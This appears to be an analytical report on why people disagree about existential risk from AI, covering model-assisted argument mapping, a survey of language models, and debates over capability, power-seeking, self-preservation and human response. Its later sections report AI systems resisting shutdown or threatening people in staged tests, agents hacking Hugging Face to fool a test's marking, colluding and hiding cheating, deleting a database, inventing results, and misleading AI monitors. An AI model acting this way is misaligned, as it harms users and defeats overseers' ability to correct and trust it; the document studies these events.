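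Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, checks both results against the source and makes the final decision. The models first summarise everything a guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then turn the summary into reasoning chains, each with a conclusion and the premises that support it. Each premise is one of five types: a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition, or a value judgement. The models also mark whether the guest stated each premise or left it implicit.

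Of 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Truong and her colleagues paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic argument from a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs. For each pair, the models judged whether the conclusions conflicted and listed the divergences, meaning the places where the two arguments contain incompatible claims about the same thing. The models also judged which divergences would disappear if the two people settled an earlier one. The others are called roots. The models found 19,499 divergences, of which 12,761 were roots.

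In the comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy, the models found three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace
- whether many good AI systems could stop a rogue one
- whether the history of people fixing dangerous technologies applies to a danger that allows no second chance

Four other disputes depended on the first of these. In one, LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it step by step, and Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. On this analysis, they could resolve this dispute only by agreeing on how gradually AI will improve.

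### Beliefs, values and definitions

The table compares the roots in the two versions. Its premises column shows how often each type appeared in the arguments the 2026 version compared.

| Type | Premises, 2026 | Roots, 2026 | Roots, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% | 37% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 27% |
| Present or past fact | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% | 1% |
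| Definition | 5% | 4% | 17% |

Forecasts and causal claims made up about two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the roots. Together, the first three rows make up 85% of the 2026 roots. These are beliefs about the world, which evidence could in principle change.

The split between values and definitions is much less reliable. Value judgements rose from 1% of roots to 11% between the versions, while definitions fell from 17% to 4%. The new version has more episodes and a revised procedure, but part of the change may come from disputes that fit either type. For example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued against Yudkowsky that claims without testable predictions are religious speculation, not science. That could be a definition of science or a judgement about which claims deserve attention. A model gave one of their divergences a label outside the five types, and the researchers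 reclassified it as a value judgement. The 11% therefore includes some disputes about standards of evidence between people who may care about the same things.

The researchers also grouped the causal arguments under five questions. These are the commonest arguments on each side, with the number of reasoning chains behind all the arguments in the group:

| Question | Commonest optimistic argument | Commonest pessimistic argument | Chains, optimistic and pessimistic |
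| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it? | AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to dominate | Misaligned superintelligence displaces people | 29 and 35 |
| How quickly could decisive abilities emerge? | There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | Technology grows faster than people's ability to manage it | 21 and 35 |
| Would advanced AI protect people or succeed them? | AI solves other existential threats | AI makes people obsolete | 20 and 16 |
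| Is precaution premature or overdue? | Other threats are more urgent | Complacency delays work on safety | 19 and 13 |
| Does the danger come from misuse or from AI acting on its own? | People are the danger, since AI is only a tool | A few people use AI to control everyone else | 12 and 16 |

Motives, control and speed attracted the most argument. The two most common arguments in the last row barely conflict, because in both, the danger comes from what people do with AI. Eight guests argued that AI could endanger civilisation through misuse but not by its own choice, and the models classified this as optimism about existential risk. A guest who feared an AI-assisted pandemic could therefore be classified as an optimist.

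### Checking the models' work

Two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed what the models had produced from the same summaries. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 of the 200 reasoning chains without reservation. That is good evidence that the chains match the summaries. But language models also wrote the summaries, so the students would not have noticed if a model had misread or dropped a remark while summarizing.

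For the comparisons between speakers, the researchers relied on agreement among the models. In 86% of cases, all three agreed on whether a pair of conclusions conflicted. DeepSeek and Claude both found a given divergence 74% of the time, and placed it in exactly the same part of the argument 60% of the time. The overall pattern of disagreement is therefore more reliable than the diagnosis of any one pair.

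The large totals also come from far fewer opinions. Each optimistic conclusion was paired with up to 106 pessimistic ones, so a single remark could produce a hundred or more divergences. To account for this, Truong and her colleagues repeatedly resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs. Forecasts were still over-represented among the roots by 11 to 19 percentage points, and causal claims by 6 to 17.

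### Premises that nobody stated

People leave out much of what their arguments depend on. In the 2025 version, 96% of the reasoning chains contained at least one implicit premise, and more than 90% of the moral premises were unstated. The models fill in premises that would connect the stated ones to the conclusion, on the assumption that the speaker is coherent.

Several premises could often fill the same gap in an argument. Suppose a guest says that AI won't destroy people because people build it. The missing premise could be that software has no goals, that engineers can choose its goals, or that people can always switch it off. Each would place the guest's disagreement with Yudkowsky at a different step, and the guest may not have decided between them. In Yampolskiy's chain, the models marked as implicit the claim that poor safety measures, continued development and malicious use together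 make catastrophe unavoidable. This claim comes almost immediately before his conclusion, and anyone who attacked it would be attacking the models' wording rather than his.

This also affects the finding that values seldom divide people. The models added "humanity being destroyed is bad" to Yampolskiy's argument as an unstated premise, and it would be natural to add it to almost anyone's. If the models add it for both speakers in a pair, the two will appear to share a value that neither mentioned. Most people do think extinction is bad, but one guest argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a biological disaster, because the AI would probably go on to do something interesting with the universe.

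The researchers say their chains describe the arguments people expressed, not everything they think, and they label the implicit premises. Repeating the comparison with only the stated premises would show how much the result depends on the implicit ones. Asking guests to correct their own chains would be better still. The Safety Camp tree has a similar risk, since its preset worldviews for prominent figures are AI-generated estimates based on public statements. Herrington and colleagues warn that those figures haven't endorsed them.

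### The survey question put to 241 language models

Researchers can also ask language models instead of people. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every available reasoning setting five times and averaged the answers.

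| | 241 language models, 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' answers were also similar on the main cause of a catastrophe. In 88% of them it was loss of control over AI, whereas the researchers in Clarke's survey were divided.

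Such close agreement is less impressive than it would be among people who had each studied the question alone, because the models learned from much the same writing, which may have included the survey question and its published results. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A model's answer may be closer to an average of what people have written than to one person's opinion, and averages vary much less than individual opinions.

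Shared sources sharply reduce how much 241 answers are worth. If the errors in any two of n answers have correlation ρ, and all the answers are equally reliable, averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in 241 answers have a correlation of 0.5, the answers are equivalent to about two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than ten. Nobody has measured the correlation here, because that would require knowing the true risk.

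The same concern applies to the models that compared Fridman's guests. If DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4.1 have learned the same standard account of AI risk, they may fill a gap in someone's argument with the same premise and then agree that it belongs there.

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models simply repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) to 13.2% at $16. More reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the top of the 90% interval. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or their developers might train them on different text and reward different answers. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out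 of the training data. If they did, the models could not simply be repeating the surveys, although their training data would still include the arguments that persuaded the people surveyed.

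## The branch points that recur: capability, goals, self-preservation and human response

The exercises had different questions and participants, so we can't pool their numbers. We can still compare which steps of the argument each exercise covered and where the answers differed most. The entry for LEAP relies on panellists' written reasons for their forecasts, as summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

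| Exercise | Steps it asked about | Where people split most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | All, as six scored premises | How hard alignment is, and whether people would lose control for good; for a few, timelines |
| Superforecasters scoring the same premises | All six | Against Carlsmith: whether an AI disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment |
| Persuasion tournament | Dates for AI abilities, total risk, and later the risk assuming AGI | How dangerous advanced AI is once it exists |
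| Adversarial collaboration | Events by 2030, long-run abilities, total risk | How soon AI displaces people as the main force in the world, and what goals it will have |
| Conditional trees | Events that would change the risk | Whether progress on alignment or visible harm is the better sign |
| Gates's interviews | Capability, alignment, incentives to avoid shutdown | The last two, which each divided researchers roughly in half |
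| Field's survey | Capability, goals, self-preservation, control | Among the separate steps, whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI |
| AI Impacts' surveys | Dates for AI abilities, the alignment problem, total risk | Total risk, with most answers between 0% and 70% in 2023 |
| LEAP, ninth wave | Total risk under slow and rapid progress | Whether warnings would bring safeguards before mass deaths |
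| Intelligence Rising games | Human response, taking capability as given | Not measured, but rival teams struggled to trust each other |
| Podcast arguments | Whatever the guests raised | AI's motives, whether people can control it, and how fast it improves |

An exercise can reveal a split only at a step its participants were asked about. Nearly all the exercises covered capability, but only Gates and Field directly asked people whether they accepted that AI would try to avoid being switched off. Differing views on capability can't explain all the disagreement, though, because most of the tournament's gap remained when forecasters assumed AGI by 2070.

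### Capability

The first branch point is whether AI will outperform people at enough of the activities that bring power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and hacking, that people can't stop it by ordinary means. Participants differ widely on the capability threshold, the level of ability at which they think the danger becomes real.

The fullest sceptical case is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubt that this will give AI power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect it to have no meaningful advantage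 in most fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feared sequence in which growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Worried researchers tend to assume that nobody can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they try to prevent the loss of control by aligning the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power, through audits, monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and cut-offs that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

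The worried side replies that these bottlenecks exist only while AI is worse than people at getting around them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by members of the AI Futures Project team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

The two camps have tried to find out how much of this they could test soon. In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. The two sides then wrote down what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

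Their statement defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if people build and deploy it within the next decade, the world won't be normal at all. The *AI 2027* side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it much later, if at all, because they think a system can reach that level only by learning from use in the real world, which takes time. Their calm about the coming decade therefore depends on the technology not arriving, as does the low estimate of the invented Chloe.

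Both sides expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently, although the *AI 2027* side said it only barely agreed. That expectation has already failed in mathematics. Gowers recounts that Jacob Tsimerman, just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

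A run of proofs by AI is strong evidence about its ability to reason but weak evidence that this ability will soon give it power over people. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a system can try a proof, check it and try again without leaving the computer. A drug trial or a new factory takes months however clever its designer is, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on such delays. They had already said in the common-ground statement that superhuman scores on a programming test wouldn't mean that AI could replace software engineers.

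Programming skill is a more direct route to power, since banks, hospitals and governments run on software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without using robots. AI systems are also software, so an AI that can write and test better AI could speed up the development of its own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, but they admit, in a passage the statement quotes, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement succeeds.

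Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions, that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in geopolitical forecasts comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence removes. A critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts both predictions among those that have failed or soon will. A good test of the persuasion prediction would have to ask more of people than earlier experiments did. Participants only had to say whether they believed something, or at most give up a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people give to charity anyway. Getting someone to do something dangerous is much harder.

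People who think the existential risk is low can still disagree about AI's capability. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, has argued that AI may already have reached something like AGI, but he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he ranks the existential risk alongside aliens landing tomorrow. A spectacular advance could change Newport's mind about the danger, but Kaplan already accepts that AI is very capable and isn't worried.

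Gary Marcus thinks most worried AI insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect an extinction event to come, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Someone who watches AI write excellent code every day has learned something important about capability, but a biologist can better judge whether that skill would help an AI make and release a deadly virus.

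### Goals and power-seeking

The second claim is that some advanced systems will pursue aims nobody intended, and will seek power over people to achieve them. The oldest objection to this claim is that software has no aims. Gowers made this argument to Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. Gowers suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky.

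In October 2026, he compared such objections to the claims of climate change deniers that anyone can answer after two seconds of searching. But he has not adopted Yudkowsky's view. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. He adds that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

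Yudkowsky and Soares, who think only behaviour matters, say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is just a question of how you define the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the question affects what we should predict. It argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines come to have real intentions, and that when challenged, they go back to talking only about behaviour.

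This objection has some force. Stockfish plays as though it wants to win, but it doesn't try to stop its opponent from closing the program. A sceptic can accept that today's AI behaves as if it has a goal inside a game, yet doubt that it pursues that goal by any available means. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, still answers "nothing much". He has been arguing with biologists about whether AI systems could evolve. That debate is relevant to the most common optimistic argument in Fridman's podcasts, that AI has no drive to dominate because it didn't evolve.

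Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, allows for the sake of argument that AI has goals, and asks what follows. He separates three claims that people often make under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with existentially catastrophic results.

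The case for catastrophe needs the claim that an AI would seek power even if that meant disempowering humanity, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker claim that power would be useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI would have to care remarkably little about such things to be willing to disempower humanity for more power.

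One defence of the third claim starts from misalignment, but Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. He also points out that many recorded cases of AI learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it was meant to open chests.

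The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and shutdown removes nearly all of them. In an invented example, a patient agent must choose between shutdown, a single state it can never leave, and a room with nine states, any of which it can reach and stay in. If we assign ten different values to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest value in one-tenth of the assignments, so the agent should avoid shutdown in the other nine-tenths.

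Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can't leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has 91 states and the room still has nine, the highest-valued state is in Dreamland in 91% of the assignments. Anyone who trusts the count should expect most agents to enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to remove. A clever agent, more plausibly, would see little difference between Dreamland and being off. But then the number of states has no bearing on what the agent does, and the original count gave no reason to expect resistance to shutdown.

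He also objects that the theorem covers every possible assignment of values, whereas training doesn't produce one at random. A decent person is hardly more likely to harm an old lady at the roadside just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her across.

A defender of Carlsmith can concede most of this and still have a good reply, because Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, while Thorstad's third claim concerns a wide range of agents. If developers built 300 systems independently, and each had a 1% chance of being dangerous in this way, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Copies of one model wouldn't count as independent chances, but they would share any flaw it had. This reply makes the argument depend more on human response, the last branch point, because people and other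 AI systems might be able to contain a single dangerous system.

The defender can also question what GPT-4o's answer proves. A model can give the right moral reasons in a chat and still act badly when its training has rewarded it for passing tests. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were language models too, violated instructions, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. Thorstad can no longer dismiss such failures as limited to simple systems. But nothing the agents did came close to seeking permanent control over humanity, so the incident supports his second claim much more than his third.

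Thorstad argues that the leading defences fail to establish the third claim, which leaves open how likely that claim is. A reader could accept every objection in his paper and still put the risk at 5%. Thorstad's own estimate of one in a thousand for Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty needs more support than the paper gives it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They think further observation is much less likely to settle the chance of a nuclear war, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and then giving them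 low priority. That objection seems right for policy, since a government that learned of a 2% chance of an impact would want to prepare while astronomers were still measuring.

### Self-preservation

The third claim is that advanced AI will act to avoid being shut down, replaced or altered, because it can't achieve its goals otherwise. Researchers have tested current models for this, typically by giving a model a task and letting it discover that someone is about to switch it off or replace it. Some models, in some runs, have disabled the shutdown mechanism or, in fictional workplaces, threatened the person responsible. The results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, and a model may treat the artificial situation as a puzzle to solve or a story to continue. Yascha Mounk raised a version of this possibility with Kaplan, noting that AI systems learn from text that includes a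 lot of science fiction about machines taking over.

The incidents of 2026 are more interesting as evidence because they weren't staged to tempt the models into misbehaving. OpenAI was giving its agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that an agent had become "hyperfocused" on its score and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

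Three investigators from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marking system (figures from SMARTmania). Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. One wrote that it should obey the "collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

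On the first reading, this is an early form of what the theory predicts. To further their goal, the agents gained access and information that nobody had given them, and they tried to hide it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months before, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She later explained that she expected agents to be able, within about six months, to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which might eventually lead to a takeover.

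The second reading is that the agents were merely too persistent. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare the July attack with two smaller cases. In April, an agent that ran into trouble on a routine job deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent, reported in August, got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In each case, the AI completed its task in a way nobody wanted. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but still holds that such systems can do terrible damage.

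The two readings are closer than they look, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI with a will of its own. The mechanism it describes is persistence on a task. The readings differ over how far the behaviour extends. An over-persistent agent stops when its task is done, while the system people fear has aims that outlast any one task and keeps everything it has gained.

Neither reading explains the agents' sacrifices well. An agent that cared only about its own score shouldn't give it up for others, and an agent that ends its run early isn't preserving itself. Their behaviour is better evidence for cooperation between AI systems than for self-preservation. This weakens a hope Aschenbrenner raised against Carlsmith, that AIs with different aims would keep each other in check. The agents cooperated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. But they had similar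 training and tasks, and rival companies' systems might behave differently.

How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Let H be the claim that future AI will seek power to a catastrophic degree, and E the discovery that agents in 2026 cheat together and hide it. On learning E, a person should multiply their odds of H by P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Someone who starts at 5% and gave E a 90% chance if H is true and a 70% chance if H is false should move only to about 6%. If they had instead given E a 10% chance if H is false, they should move to about 32%. A sceptic who always expected AI to cheat on tests can therefore reasonably stay calm, but one who had said that well-trained language models would understand instructions too well to do this should be more worried now.

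In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 cases in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents had escaped from test environments, invented results and tried to hide what they had done, among other things. These cases make it hard to blame a single careless test. But they mainly involve deception and unauthorised access, and most of the worry about self-preservation still rests on staged experiments. The July attack also does not settle the adversarial collaboration's best question, which requires evidence that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

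### Human response

The less worried side makes the last claim, that people will notice dangerous behaviour and correct it before the damage becomes irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to filter out such behaviour through the ordinary way they adopt technology. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before they trusted such a system with anything important.

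They support this with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo moved cautiously and now leads the industry. Regulators took away the licence of its more aggressive competitor, Cruise, which later fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went less well. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

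The Hugging Face attack has features of both histories. The agents misbehaved during a test, where the filter is supposed to catch them, and OpenAI has since slowed some research and strengthened its monitoring. But the test did damage outside the company. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking through systems for two months before anyone realised. As with social media, people disagree about what went wrong, and what a company fixes will depend on whether it blames its security or its models' aims.

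OpenAI limited METR's investigation to a single week of the agents' activity and let the investigators into its offices for only a few days. They had so much material that they needed AI to read it, and they used models similar to those involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about persuasion, which concerned whether AI could persuade people. If people increasingly rely on AI to monitor AI, an agent may only have to persuade another model.

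Several leaders responded quickly once the public became alarmed. Four days after Jacob Coxon's warning in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised to give independent examiners permanent access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026). Donald Trump worried about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI", and the newspaper's columnist thought it might be impossible to include China in any agreement. Members of Congress have proposed independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

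LEAP's panellists had considered the same question in May and June 2026, before the attack became public. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller warning events to force the adoption of protective rules before deaths reached that scale.

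They also disagreed about what would make a government act. Those who expected an early restriction on releasing an AI model pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers that the European Union was about to gain under its AI Act. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies, such as Anthropic's, would take the place of regulation by making it seem unnecessary. They also thought that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

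Their forecasts suggest that many experts didn't think a disaster had to come before a government restricted a model's release. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The median chance of an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage was 62% by 2050, and the median expert assigned a quarter of that probability to the years up to 2031. Multiplying these two medians gives a chance of about 16% by 2031. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This shows that a government can move quickly, though it didn't count as a restriction on initial release because both models were already out.

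A rule adopted in time can still fail. Soares had argued that a useful warning needs an AI strong enough to do great damage but weak enough for people to stop. July's agents were easy to stop once people noticed them. Cotra doubts that there will be another warning before it is too late, since future agents could be better at hiding what they do. An optimist can answer that monitoring will also improve, and that defenders can examine a model's internal workings while the model can't examine theirs. Neither side can yet say whether concealment or monitoring will improve faster.

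### What further evidence could reach

Recent evidence has shifted the debate most at the first branch point, capability. It is now harder to doubt that AI can do original intellectual work, though people can still doubt that this gives it power over the physical world. The simple objection that software has no wants is also weaker, because it does little to help predict what agents like those in July will do. Sceptics now have a stronger case if they question, as Thorstad does, how far an AI would go to pursue its goals.

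Researchers could learn more about self-preservation from incidents that have already happened. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. The investigators could then try to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Giving the same agents a task they had already finished, and then an order to stop, would help researchers distinguish over-persistence from aims that outlast the task.

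Experiments like these can't directly test the catastrophic version of the claim, because researchers can't offer an AI a real chance of permanent control over humanity to see whether it declines. They can stage one, but a capable system might recognise the test and behave well for that reason. Human response is similarly hard to test, because every warning so far has come from systems that people could still switch off.
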